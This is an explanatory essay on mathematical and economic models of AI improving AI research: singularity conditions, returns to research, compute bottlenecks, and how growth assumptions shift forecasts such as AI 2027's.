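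Ord's version of Solomonoff's series meets both conditions, because its step times add up to four years and repeated doubling gives unlimited gains. Rule (c) also meets them if each generation produces one doubling, because its step times add up to ten years.

A singularity requires both conditions. If the nth step takes 1/n years, the total time (1 + ½ + ⅓ + … years) is infinite, so no gain per step can produce a singularity. If the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 years, the total time is finite, and a singularity follows even if the nth step adds only 1/n to A, because those gains still add up to infinity.

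The gain per step therefore hardly affects whether A becomes infinite, provided that the gain doesn't shrink too quickly. A constant gain of 1 per step is enough if the steps shorten fast enough. Ord concludes that the shrinking generation time causes the whole effect. He also concludes that super-exponential growth without a singularity should be the default expectation, although it looked like a curiosity in the continuous equations.

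### From human speed to machine speed

The theorem rules out a singularity if there is any minimum generation time, even one second. Ord thinks a minimum is very likely. Some loops in AI development are already short. An AI agent can rewrite its scaffold, the software that gives it tools and organises its work, in seconds. But if it changes only the scaffold and not the underlying model, it will probably run out of improvements quickly. Better pretraining takes months, and a successor to the machines that print today's most advanced chips could take decades. AI might shorten all of these loops considerably, but each probably has some minimum duration.

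What happens at the minimum depends on the gain per step. If each generation adds a fixed amount, growth becomes linear. If each generation multiplies A by a fixed factor, which Ord finds quite plausible, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. On that assumption, Ord describes a path with four phases:

1. People do all the research, and A grows exponentially at human speed.
2. AI takes over more and more of the work, the generation time falls, and the growth rate climbs.
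3. The generation time reaches its minimum, and A grows exponentially at machine speed.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off.

Applying a minimum to rule (c) shows how the second phase gives way to the third. Suppose that every generation doubles A, the first takes a year, and each one after that takes 10% less time until it reaches the minimum:

| Minimum generation time | Doublings before the minimum applies | Year in which it applies | Doublings completed by year 10 | Level at year 10 |
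|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 7 | 5.2 | 16 | 66,000 |
| 3 months | 14 | 7.7 | 23 | 8.4 million |
| 1 month | 24 | 9.2 | 33 | 8.6 billion |
| None | No limit | – | Infinite | Infinite |

With a minimum doubling time of one month, the curve is identical to rule (c) for more than nine years and 24 doublings, then grows about 4,000-fold a year instead of becoming infinite. With a six-month minimum, growth stops accelerating soon after year five, and by year ten the result is close to rule (b)'s.

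In practice, the growth rate would probably level off gradually as it neared its maximum. Ord notes that its yearly increase would start to shrink before the phase ended, so a hyperbola or any other simple accelerating curve would fit only the earlier part of the phase.

The plateau in the fourth phase could have several causes. Ord lists limits to intelligence itself, to what silicon chips or neural networks can do, and to the data available for training. Progress might also stall well before any of these because of weaknesses in the AI system that started the process. A common equation for the approach to a ceiling K is the logistic:

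dA/dt = k·A·(1 − A/K)

When A is 1% of the ceiling, its growth rate is 1% below the maximum, and when A is 10% of the ceiling, it is 10% below. Someone who watched only the growth rate would have little warning of the ceiling until A was within a factor of ten of it.

If METR is right that AI accounts for most of the recent acceleration at Anthropic, the company has entered the second phase. To find out how far this phase could go, outsiders would need to know how long each loop takes and how much shorter it could get. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for reinforcement learning on tasks a computer can check.

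### Very fast growth without a singularity

Ord's result is a weak reason for reassurance, because growth can be extremely fast without reaching infinity. In the example with one-year generations, A grew by a factor of more than three million in five years. The theorem limits how many steps can happen by a given date, but not how much each step can achieve.

Whether a curve has a singularity can be a misleading guide to how fast it grows, as in the two examples that show how sharp the theorem's conditions are. In the first, the nth step takes 1/n years and multiplies A by 2^A. There is never a singularity, but if A starts at 1, it reaches 2, then 8, then 2,048, and after the fourth step, just over two years in, it has 620 digits. In the second, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 years and adds 1/n to A. There is a singularity after about 101 years, but one month before it, A has gained only about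 710. Any real process would hit a physical limit long before the remaining growth took place.

Ord agrees that singularities are mainly useful for describing how a process behaves before it reaches its limits, and doubts that anyone in the field expects a literal infinity. A continuous model with a singularity could still describe most of an intelligence explosion. If the generation time fell by 10% per loop for a long while, a hyperbola would fit well until the generation time neared its minimum. The steps may also blur together, since companies run many loops at once and can start using a better tool before a model is finished.

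Economists have sometimes rejected such models on principle. Sandberg (2009), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, describes a paper on the growth of knowledge that ruled out any model in which knowledge starts from zero or becomes infinite at a finite date. Among equations of the form dA/dt = k·A^p, only p = 1 meets both requirements, so the paper concluded that knowledge must grow exponentially. Sandberg objects that a highly simplified model need not hold for all time. A model with a singularity can fit present and near-future growth accurately and then stop applying.

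World population is the best historical example. The economist Michael Kremer found that over the past million years the population's growth rate had been roughly proportional to its size, which corresponds to p = 2. In Sandberg's account of Kremer's model, a larger population includes more people with the talent to advance technology, and better technology supports a larger population. The model implies an infinite population at a finite date. Population stopped following this hyperbolic curve in the 1970s, but the curve fits most of human history far better than any exponential.

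The departure also shows that extrapolating a hyperbola is dangerous. A forecaster who trusted the fit in 1960 would have had a very long record to support it, but would still have been wrong about the next few decades. The record for AI is only a few years long, and nobody has measured the minimum generation time. A hyperbola with a limit and one without give nearly the same forecast for the next few doublings. They diverge only when the generation time approaches its minimum or A nears its ceiling.

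AI could also transform the pace of research without any lasting acceleration. Ord notes that if automated research ran at a constant ten times the speed of human research, each year would bring a decade of progress at the old pace. A seven-month doubling time would fall to three weeks, but growth would still be exponential and appear as a straight line on a logarithmic chart.

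## Self-improvement and the growth rate of AI research

Better AI adds to the effort going into AI research, but each improvement tends to be harder to find than the last. Progress accelerates by itself only if the first effect outweighs the second. Economists compare the two effects with an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth, and most models of AI improving AI are versions of that equation.

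### The research equation

Jones's equation is:

dA/dt = δ·L^λ·A^(1−β)

Here A is algorithmic efficiency, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that sets how productive they are. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) defines algorithmic efficiency as the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability. Whitfill and colleagues' model of a compute slowdown has the same form, with experiments in place of researchers.

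The exponent λ accounts for duplicated effort. Teams working in parallel sometimes make the same discovery, so twice as many researchers usually achieve less than twice as much. If λ is 0.5, it takes four times as many researchers to make progress twice as fast.

The exponent β sets how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5 and the team stays the same size, A's growth rate halves by the time A has quadrupled. Steady exponential growth therefore needs a growing team. As in the compute-slowdown model, A then grows at λ/β times the growth rate of its research input, here the number of researchers.

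Cunningham and colleagues note that industries from farming to semiconductors have needed ever more research effort to keep improving at a steady rate, so β was well above zero in all of them.

### When AI does the research

Now suppose that AI systems can do all of this research as well as people. The number of AI researchers a company can run depends on its compute, C, and on how efficiently its algorithms use that compute. In suitable units, L = C·A. (This assumes that whatever makes training more efficient makes running the models more efficient too.) If C is fixed, the equation becomes:

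dA/dt = δ·C^λ·A^(1+λ−β)

This is the accelerating-growth equation dA/dt = k·A^p, with p = 1 + λ − β. Each doubling takes 2^(β−λ) times as long as the one before. The table shows what happens when λ is 0.5 and the first doubling takes a year.

| β | Exponent p | Ratio λ/β | Each doubling compared with the last | Time for 10 doublings | Time for 20 doublings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 1.1 | 1.25 | 7% shorter | 7.5 years | 11 years |
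| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | The same | 10 years | 20 years |
| 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.83 | 7% longer | 14 years | 42 years |

With β at 0.4, doubling times shrink fast enough that the equation reaches infinity after about 15 years, although a minimum generation time would prevent that in practice. Progress keeps slowing if β is 0.6, even though AI does all the work.

Papers on this subject define r in two ways. Some use it for the exponent 1 + λ − β and others for the ratio λ/β, which is the number of times A doubles when research inputs double once. Both definitions give the same threshold, because each quantity is above 1 exactly when λ is larger than β. The values differ away from the threshold. In the first row of the table, for example, r is 1.1 under one definition and 1.25 under the other.

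### Estimates of the returns to research

The ratio is easier to estimate than λ or β separately. As long as A has grown at a steady rate, the ratio equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research inputs.

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, applied this to computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers as the measure of input. Their central estimates were above the threshold of 1 in all three fields, but the uncertainty was large enough that values below it were also plausible.

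Ho and Whitfill also tried a measure based on OpenAI's inputs since late 2022. The company's compute had grown at a rate of about 1.3 a year and its staff at about 0.85. They guessed that compute took two-thirds of the research budget and weighted it accordingly, which gives a combined growth rate of about 1.15. They put the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency at 1.1, or 3x a year. Dividing 1.1 by 1.15 gives a ratio of 0.96, just below the threshold.

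Estimates of algorithmic progress vary enough to change that answer. The ratio would be 1.09 at 3.5x a year, the figure from Whitfill and colleagues, and 2 at 10x a year, the highest estimate that Cunningham and colleagues list.

The inputs are also uncertain. AI companies borrow ideas from universities and from each other, so counting only one company's staff and chips leaves those contributions out. Ho and Whitfill think academic inputs have probably grown more slowly than company inputs. If so, a complete count would show slower growth in inputs, and therefore higher returns.

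Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued in 2025 that returns could be high enough for progress to accelerate once AI has automated AI research. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, extended that work by also modelling the initial speed-up from automation and the distance to the limits of software. Both papers draw heavily on the same 2024 estimates, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

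All of these estimates also apply Jones's equation far outside the range of the data behind it. Jones wrote it for economies in which research inputs grow by a few per cent a year, whereas automation could multiply those inputs by orders of magnitude within a few years. The equation also accounts for the number of researchers but not their ability, and as Ho and Whitfill point out, even infinitely many copies of GPT-2 would probably achieve little.

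### How much each model helps with the next

Cunningham and colleagues avoid counting AI researchers. They ask how much a more capable model adds to research effort, by which they mean the combined contribution of people, AI agents and experiments. Capabilities then feed on themselves if:

(return to research) × (research effort gained per ECI point) × (ECI points gained from algorithms) > 1

The return to research is again the ratio λ/β. Cunningham and colleagues set it to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have grown about 3x a year. For the last term they use 6.5, the number of ECI points a model gains when effective compute rises by a factor of e (about 2.7). A tenfold increase in effective compute would add 15 points. The condition therefore holds if one extra ECI point raises research effort by at least 1/6.5, or about 15%.

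One estimate of how close AI companies are to the required feedback strength uses a survey in which Anthropic's staff reported getting about four times as much done with Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 ECI points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out when AI's effect on engineers' productivity was still in doubt. Spreading the fourfold gain over those 16 points gives (ln 4)/16, or about 9% per point. The feedback strength would then be about 0.56, a little over half of what is required.

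The 9% may be too high. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* states that the true gain was probably somewhat below fourfold, and a twofold gain would give only 4% per point. People's work is also only one part of research effort, so total effort rises by less than their productivity does.

However, the recent gain per point can be much higher than the average over 16 points. For example, if productivity doubled over the first 12 points and doubled again over the last four, the recent gain would be 17% per point, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the gain per point to be rising.

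The threshold is also uncertain. If algorithmic efficiency grows 10x a year instead of 3x, the return to research doubles and the threshold falls to 7%, which Anthropic would already have passed. But the Llama models that Ho and colleagues studied gained only 7 to 11 ECI points from a tenfold increase in compute, rather than 15, and using those gains would raise the threshold to between 21% and 33%. In a note published by METR, two of the paper's authors call the calibration very loose and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The published figures are not enough to determine whether AI companies have passed the threshold.

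### Whether experiments become the bottleneck

Researchers need compute to test their ideas. If AI multiplies the number of researchers but not the number of chips, most of the new researchers may be left waiting to run experiments. How much this matters depends on how well careful thought can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution, σ. This elasticity is the percentage by which companies raise their ratio of compute to researchers when wages rise 1% relative to the price of compute.

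A common formula for total research effort is:

F = (γ·K^ρ + (1−γ)·L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is the compute available for experiments, L is the number of researchers, and γ is the weight of compute. Both K and L equal 1 at the start. If σ is below 1, ρ is negative, and L^ρ shrinks towards zero as L grows. Research effort then approaches a ceiling of γ^(1/ρ), however many researchers there are:

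| σ | ρ | Ceiling on research effort if γ is 1/2 | Ceiling if γ is 2/3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.91 | −0.1 | 1,024x | 58x |
| 0.83 | −0.2 | 32x | 7.6x |
| 0.67 | −0.5 | 4x | 2.3x |
| 0.5 | −1 | 2x | 1.5x |

Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* uses a ρ of −0.2 and finds that even an unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. The speedup approaches that limit slowly as researchers are added. With γ at 1/2, it is sixfold with a hundred times as many researchers and 24-fold with a million times as many.

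If σ is exactly 1, there is no ceiling, but the share of effort that depends on compute stops growing. The exponent on L falls from λ to (1 − γ)·λ. Ho and Whitfill put γ at about two-thirds, which cuts the ratio λ/β to a third of its value and brings all their estimates below 1. On their OpenAI figures, algorithmic efficiency would have to grow more than 30x a year for the ratio to stay above 1.

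Only when σ is above 1 does the original condition, λ larger than β, apply unchanged.

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) estimated σ from 27 observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, each covering one company in one year. They looked at how the ratio of research compute to staff changed as compute became cheaper relative to wages. The estimate was 2.58, with a standard error of 0.66 after allowing for errors in the data. At that value, halving the price of compute would lead a company to use six times as much of it per researcher.

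They then assumed that useful experiments have to be nearly as large as the biggest training runs. This gave a σ of −0.10, with a standard error of 0.42. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers are useless without extra experiments.

The two results differ because the price of a single operation fell while the price of a frontier-sized experiment rose. Companies spent a growing share of their research budgets on compute throughout. If compute is counted in operations, this suggests that they were using it to replace labour as it got cheaper. If it is counted in frontier-sized experiments, they kept spending more as the price rose, which suggests that they couldn't use labour instead.

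Neither version is reliable. If the first were correct, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, but it changed it completely. The first estimate also falls to 1.49 when the data start in 2020, and to 0.89 when Whitfill and Wu calculate compute prices differently. They describe the results of these checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below 1, while the first estimate is above it. A value of 0.89 would still imply only a mild bottleneck, with a ceiling of more than 300x if γ is 1/2.

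The second version has weaker data. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. This makes the number of frontier-sized experiments constant by assumption. Josh You later estimated that experiments used 90% of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 and final training runs used 10%. If the assumed ratio was wrong by the same factor every year, σ would be unaffected, because a constant factor changes only the intercept of the regression, but the estimate could be badly wrong if the true ratio changed over the decade.

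### Small experiments and large ones

The dispute depends largely on whether small experiments can show what will work at full scale. If better algorithms double A, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and also repeat last year's experiments twice as often. Both inputs to research double, so total effort doubles whatever the value of σ, and the bottleneck disappears.

This argument fails if researchers always need experiments close to the current frontier. The number they can run is research compute divided by the compute of a frontier training run. A better algorithm increases the effective compute of both by the same factor, so the number of experiments does not change.

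Evidence since 2025 gives some support to the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues cite a study by Hans Gundlach and others, which found that pretraining algorithms improved about 2.5x a year at frontier scale but only 1.5x at small scale. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* similarly suggests that a few methods that work better in larger runs may account for much of the measured gain. In the extreme case, a fixed supply of training compute would eventually stop capabilities from growing, however good the algorithms became. But researchers may have found methods that suit large runs because they had the compute for large runs. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well in small runs.

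In an experiment at Anthropic, Claude agents worked for a total of 800 hours on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak supervisor's result and the best possible one, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. However, the agents' result did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models.

METR has tested how much progress extra AI labour produces on one problem, which was to speed up the training of the small nanoGPT model. Human work cost roughly $2,500 per 1% improvement. Agents found their first improvements much more cheaply but found little more after a few thousand dollars of spending. The agents' results came from a single run, so they are weak evidence about research in general.

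OpenAI's use of compute, however, suggests that it thinks labour also limits its research. It reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months. The share probably started very small, but a company that thought experiments were its only constraint would have little reason to give up compute for more labour.

Adding researchers may also fail to help because they get in each other's way or have to wait for earlier results. Trammell (2026) argues in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* that standard models wrongly let any number of researchers work usefully at once. No number of engineers can double a robot factory's productivity in ten minutes, because they have to design, install and test each change before planning the next. AI agents can share code and start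 with identical knowledge, so automation could bring a large one-time improvement in coordination. After that, progress might depend on how fast people and AI find better ways to divide the work.

Experiments inside AI companies could settle much of this. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving randomly chosen research teams more or less compute and measuring how much they discover. Cunningham and colleagues suggest a survey, which would be cheaper, asking managers how much faster they would progress with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. If doubling either one alone would speed up progress only a little but doubling both would speed it up a lot, σ is low.

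### Feedback through hardware and revenue

The equations so far hold compute fixed, but better AI can help produce more compute. AI could design better chips, and a company with better models earns more money to buy chips. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) presents a model in which several areas of research help each other and economic growth pays for more research.

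Two areas of research that speed each other up can accelerate together even if neither could alone. Suppose that a 1% improvement in software raises the speed of software research by 0.8% and of hardware research by 0.3%, and that a 1% improvement in hardware raises the speed of hardware research by 0.8% and of software research by 0.3%. If only software improves, the speed of software research rises by less than the level of software, so software's growth rate falls. If both improve by 1%, the speed of research in each rises by 1.1%, so both growth rates rise.

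In one simulation by Davidson and colleagues, full automation of software research and 5% automation in other sectors lead to a singularity within six years. They also find that bottlenecks need not prevent this if AI automates further tasks quickly enough. Feedback loops through hardware and revenue are probably slower than the software loop because companies have to build factories and data centres.

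The same logic applies to companies that learn from each other. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) shows that an industry can be above the threshold even when every company in it is below. Estimates for a single company, such as the 9% figure for Anthropic, could therefore miss an industry-wide acceleration.

### Accelerations that run out

An acceleration can be self-sustaining for a while and then stop. Cunningham and colleagues expect this pattern because AI will probably help with some parts of model training much more than others. Suppose training consists of two processes that each use half the compute. If AI cut the compute used by one of them to almost nothing, overall efficiency would only double, and further progress would depend entirely on the other. Some parts also have little room for improvement. Code that already achieves 50% of a chip's theoretical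 maximum performance can become at most twice as fast.

Data could be another limit. If most algorithmic progress is really better training data, as the researcher Beren Millidge has argued, AI would have to produce or find good data to sustain that progress. Filtering existing text probably gives a one-time gain, but AI may be able to keep building new environments for reinforcement learning.

AI could also improve algorithms at an accelerating rate without becoming much better at anything else. It is already strong at well-defined optimisation problems, where a computer can check the result, and those skills are enough to keep the research loop going. Capabilities that matter to the wider economy might depend on data that better algorithms can't replace. Growth would then be very fast in mathematics and programming but ordinary elsewhere. However, a better algorithm for learning from few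 examples could spread the gains to other areas.

Politics is the last item on Cunningham and colleagues' list. Local opposition stopped at least 20 data centre projects in the United States in the first three months of 2026.

### Three kinds of speed-up

People use "recursive self-improvement" to mean any feedback from AI to AI research, feedback strong enough to make growth super-exponential, or AI that builds its successor without human help. Cunningham and colleagues therefore avoid the term. They define *self-sustaining acceleration* as acceleration that continues without any growth in human labour, compute or other outside inputs. Full automation does not guarantee this, as the example with β at 0.6 showed.

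Two weaker kinds of speed-up can look very similar. In the first, AI tools make researchers more productive once. The growth rate jumps, then drifts back as ideas get harder to find, though the gain in A is permanent. In the second, the growth rate stays higher because AI multiplies the effect of growing compute, but the feedback loop is too weak to run without growth in compute.

The formula for the second of these follows from the research equation. If λ is smaller than β and AI does all the research, the growth rate settles where λ times the growth rate of C·A equals β times the growth rate of A. This gives:

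growth rate of A = λ/(β − λ) · growth rate of C

With λ at 0.5 and β at 0.6, A grows five times as fast as compute. If human researchers did the work instead, and their numbers grew as fast as compute, A would grow only 0.83 times as fast as compute. Automation therefore makes A grow six times as fast without crossing the threshold. A loop of strength m multiplies the growth rate by 1/(1 − m), which is about 2.3 for Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 0.56. A loop well below the threshold could therefore double the pace, as METR reported at Anthropic.

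The next table gives an example of each kind. Before the change, A doubles once a year in all three.

- In the one-time speed-up, AI makes researchers four times as effective in year 0. λ and β are both 0.5, and the number of researchers doubles every year.
- For the lasting higher growth rate, AI takes over all research in year 0. λ is 0.5, β is 0.6, and compute doubles every year.
- For self-sustaining acceleration, AI also takes over all research, but β is 0.4 and compute stays fixed.

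| Year | One-time speed-up (doublings per year) | Lasting higher growth rate | Self-sustaining acceleration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 1.3 | 1.7 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 2.5 | 1.4 |
| 8 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.2 |
| 10 | 1.0 | 4.4 | 3.3 |
| 12 | 1.0 | 4.7 | 5.9 |
| 14 | 1.0 | 4.8 | 34 |

The self-sustaining case progresses more slowly than the one that depends on growing compute for more than eleven years, so an observer who looked only at the pace of progress would mistake the compute-dependent case for the self-sustaining one. Burtsev reaches the same conclusion in a more general model, where rapid progress is neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that AI development amplifies itself.

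Forecasters could tell these cases apart by seeing how the pace changes when outside inputs stop growing faster or stop growing at all. If compute stopped growing in year 6 of the second example, the pace would fall from 3.3 doublings a year to 2.3 within two years. In the third example, compute is already fixed and the pace keeps rising. A one-time speed-up can be identified sooner, because the pace falls back even while the number of researchers keeps growing as before.

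Leading companies are unlikely to freeze their compute as an experiment, but OpenAI's spending projections imply that its compute growth will slow from about 2028, which would be a partial test. If algorithmic progress kept speeding up while growth in compute, staff and data slowed, that would be strong evidence of self-sustaining acceleration.

Companies could find out earlier by measuring the self-improvement loop directly. For several successive models, they would need to record how much each one raised research productivity at a given level of compute and staffing, and how much harder the next improvement was to find. Cunningham and colleagues ask companies to publish the growth of algorithmic efficiency, how they divide research spending among people, experiments and AI agents, and the share of technical advances that AI produces.

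These measurements matter because a company could cross the threshold without anyone noticing. In Burtsev's model, an improvement helps only after a full development cycle, which limits how fast its effects can compound. If λ/β is 1.25 and a cycle takes six months, the advantage from a small improvement takes at least 19 months to double, however much research the company does.

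## How growth assumptions change forecast dates

Suppose a forecaster in May 2026 wanted to predict when AI systems would complete tasks that take a programmer a month, a year or ten years. METR's measurements of the 50% time horizon had reached about 16 hours by then, which was also the limit of what its tasks could measure reliably. A working month is about 167 hours and a working year about 2,000. The table gives the wait for each target under three growth rules:

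| Target | Doublings needed | Seven months each | Four months each | Four months at first, each later doubling 10% shorter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 167 hours | 3.4 | 24 months (May 2028) | 14 months (July 2027) | 12 months (May 2027) |
| 2,000 hours | 7.0 | 49 months (June 2030) | 28 months (September 2028) | 21 months (February 2028) |
| 20,000 hours | 10.3 | 72 months (May 2032) | 41 months (October 2029) | 26 months (July 2028) |

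Changing the growth rule shifts the forecast date for the one-month target by a year and the date for the ten-year target by almost four years. The second and third rules start at the same pace, so their dates are only about two months apart for the one-month target, but they are 15 months apart for the ten-year target.

The choice of target can matter just as much. At seven months per doubling, a forecaster who thinks automating a programmer's job requires a ten-year horizon will expect that automation four years later than one who thinks a one-month horizon is enough. Under the third rule, the difference is only 14 months. The curve under that rule becomes infinite after 40 months, in September 2029, so it passes every finite target before then.

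Forecast dates also depend on the required success rate. Claude Opus 4.6's 80% horizon was about a tenth of its 50% horizon. If the same ratio held at 16 hours, a forecaster who wanted 80% reliability would have to start from 1.6 hours, which adds 3.3 doublings. Every date would then be 23 months later if the horizon doubles every seven months, or 13 months later if it doubles every four.

### The AI 2027 timelines model

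The best-known forecast of this type accompanied AI 2027, a scenario that Daniel Kokotajlo and others at the AI Futures Project released in April 2025. Its main forecasters, Eli Lifland and Nikola Jurkovic, estimated when a superhuman coder would arrive. In one of their two methods, they extrapolated METR's 80% time horizon from 15 minutes in early 2025 to the length they thought a superhuman coder would need. Lifland's central estimate of that length was ten years, and Jurkovic's was a month and a half.

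They expected the first doubling to take 4.5 months. This was a compromise between the 80% horizon's long-run doubling time of 7.5 months and its faster recent growth. AI 2027 splits the probability between three growth rules, which *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, another version of the same forecast, spells out. Each doubling takes as long as the last, 10% less time or 10% more. With the forecasters' central estimates, the rules give these waits, before any allowance for AI speeding up research:

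| Growth rule | Lifland's weight | Jurkovic's weight | Wait for 1.5 months | Wait for 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 10% shorter | 45% | 40% | 29 months | 37 months |
| Constant doubling time | 45% | 50% | 45 months | 73 months |
| Each doubling 10% longer | 10% | 10% | 71 months | 168 months |

Replacing Jurkovic's target with Lifland's delays the forecast date by 28 months if the doubling time is constant, but by only 8 months if doubling times shrink. The forecasters' large disagreement about the target therefore has much less effect under shrinking doubling times, the assumption that gives the earliest dates.

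The simulation then sped up progress to account for AI's help with research. This speed-up grew as AI approached the target, and it applied to all three rules, so even the "exponential" branch accelerated. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025) later reported that, under Lifland's median settings, a superhuman coder arrives in January 2027 with shrinking doublings and in September 2028 without them.

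If we count the table's waits from April 2025 and add the forecasters' four months for making the system cheap and fast, the waits would end around September 2028 and September 2031. The assumed help from AI therefore brought the first date forward by roughly 20 months and the second by roughly three years, about as much as the choice between the two growth rules did.

Lifland and Jurkovic preferred their other method, "benchmarks and gaps". It extends the time horizon only to about 100 hours, then adds direct estimates of how long AI will take to overcome each remaining weakness, such as difficulty with large and complex software projects. The growth rule matters less in this method because the horizon has fewer doublings to go. But the direct estimates add up to about two years, and they can't be tested against past data.

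### The critique of the curve

The most detailed criticism came from a computational physicist known as titotal, in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*. The first objection is that the date on which the accelerating curve becomes infinite does not depend on AI's current ability. For any curve of this type, the time until it becomes infinite is the first doubling time divided by the fraction by which each doubling is shorter than the last. Here that is 4.5 months divided by 0.1, or 45 months.

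A Reddit user tested this by cutting the starting horizon from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds. The most likely arrival date was still in 2026, although the median moved to 2035. The change adds about 36 doublings, which would take more than 13 years at a constant 4.5 months each. On the accelerating curve, they delay reaching Lifland's ten-year target by only 8 months.

The forecasters replied that they would have given rapid acceleration a much lower probability if horizons had been that short, so their 10% was a judgement about the current level only. A model fitted to horizons of 15 minutes therefore need not work for nanoseconds. They also accepted that the simulation handled acceleration crudely. The original model gave the 10% no margin of uncertainty, but Lifland added one in a later version.

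titotal also found the reasons for acceleration weak. Lifland and Jurkovic had argued that the step from one-month to two-month tasks takes less new skill than the step from one-day to two-day tasks. titotal doubted this for language models, because they learn from examples and the internet has far more tutorials for short tasks than for long ones. Another of the forecasters' arguments pointed the wrong way. They had noted that companies now release models sooner after training them. But METR plots models by release date, so shrinking delays make public progress look faster than progress inside the companies. Lifland agreed to drop the argument.

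Lifland still thinks the case for acceleration gets stronger as tasks get longer, since going from 100 years to 1,000 seems much easier than going from one day to ten. Some later evidence supports this for software tasks whose results are easy to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* argues that the 50% horizon on these tasks is already growing super-exponentially. An agent that notices and repairs its own mistakes can keep working on such tasks almost indefinitely.

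Another objection is that the model's accelerating curve did not match METR's earlier measurements when titotal ran the model backwards. The assumed speed-up from AI also implied that progress in 2025 was 66% faster than in 2022, whereas Jurkovic's own estimate of AI's effect on algorithmic progress was 3–30%. The curve that AI 2027's promoters had been comparing with new METR results did not come from the model. Lifland apologised for the graph and paid titotal a $500 bounty for finding mistakes.

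Curves that fit past data about equally well can give very different forecasts. titotal fitted two accelerating curves to METR's 11 data points, each with three adjustable numbers, and could hardly tell them apart. In the first, each doubling takes 8.4% less time than the last, and the time horizon becomes infinite by 2030. In the second, the growth rate rises by a fixed amount each year, and the horizon is a few months at that date. Lifland agreed that the choice of curve was fairly arbitrary but found the second less plausible.

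titotal then drew six curves that someone could defend by choosing which data to trust:

| Curve | Reaches 1.5 months | Reaches 10 years |
|---|---|---|
| Each doubling 20% shorter | Mid-2026 | Mid-2026 |
| AI 2027's accelerating curve, with Jurkovic's settings | Mid-2026 | End of 2026 |
| Exponential at the 2024–2025 pace | Mid-2027 | Mid-2029 |
| Growth rate rising by a fixed amount each year | Mid-2029 | Mid-2031 |
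| Exponential at METR's long-run pace | 2031 | 2035 |
| Levelling off at 10 hours | Never | Never |

The first two curves were wrong, since no AI system reached an 80% horizon of a month and a half in mid-2026. How well the others fit depends on which horizon we check. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 80% horizon was 15 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.6's was about 70 minutes a year later. METR's seven-month doubling trend would have given 49 minutes, AI 2027's starting pace 95 minutes, and its accelerating curve 115 minutes, even without help from AI. On this measure, progress was faster than METR's trend and slower than AI 2027's projections. The 50% horizon grew from 59 minutes to 12 hours in the same year, faster than all three.

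Lifland defended the model overall, arguing that a forecaster has to include important factors even without data on them, and that the model was still the "least bad" one available. That is a fair reason to publish a model with guessed inputs, but titotal's curves show that most of the precision in the resulting date comes from those guesses.

### How the AI Futures Project's dates moved

The group has revised its forecasts several times since. The milestones changed along the way, so the dates in different rows are not always comparable:

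| Update | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median | Main reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | Automated coder | About 2030 | 2032 | New methods |
| April 2026 | Automated coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 | Faster measured growth, plus a lower target for Kokotajlo |
| August 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | End of 2028 | About 2030 | New methods, with little effect on the dates |
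| November 2026 | Superhuman AI researcher | 2027 | 2027 | New evidence from Anthropic |

An *automated coder* is good enough that a company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for programming. A *superhuman AI researcher* can also take over the rest of AI research, including choosing which experiments to run.

In December 2025 the group replaced the AI 2027 model. With Lifland's median settings, the date for a superhuman coder moved back five years, from January 2027 to December 2031. Kokotajlo and colleagues break the change down roughly as follows:

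| Change to the model | Delay |
|---|---|
| Less help from AI before it can fully automate coding | 2 years |
| Slower growth in the leading company's compute and staff | 1 year |
| Research limited by compute for experiments | 1 year |
| Other settings, mostly for time horizons | 1 year |

The largest part of the five-year change came from correcting a mistake. In the old model, if AI permanently doubled research output, software would keep improving twice as fast, because the model left out that improvements get harder to find. Only about 0.6 years of the change came from new measurements, in which the 80% horizon had grown more slowly than expected. The slower growth in compute and staff was a new assumption about the future.

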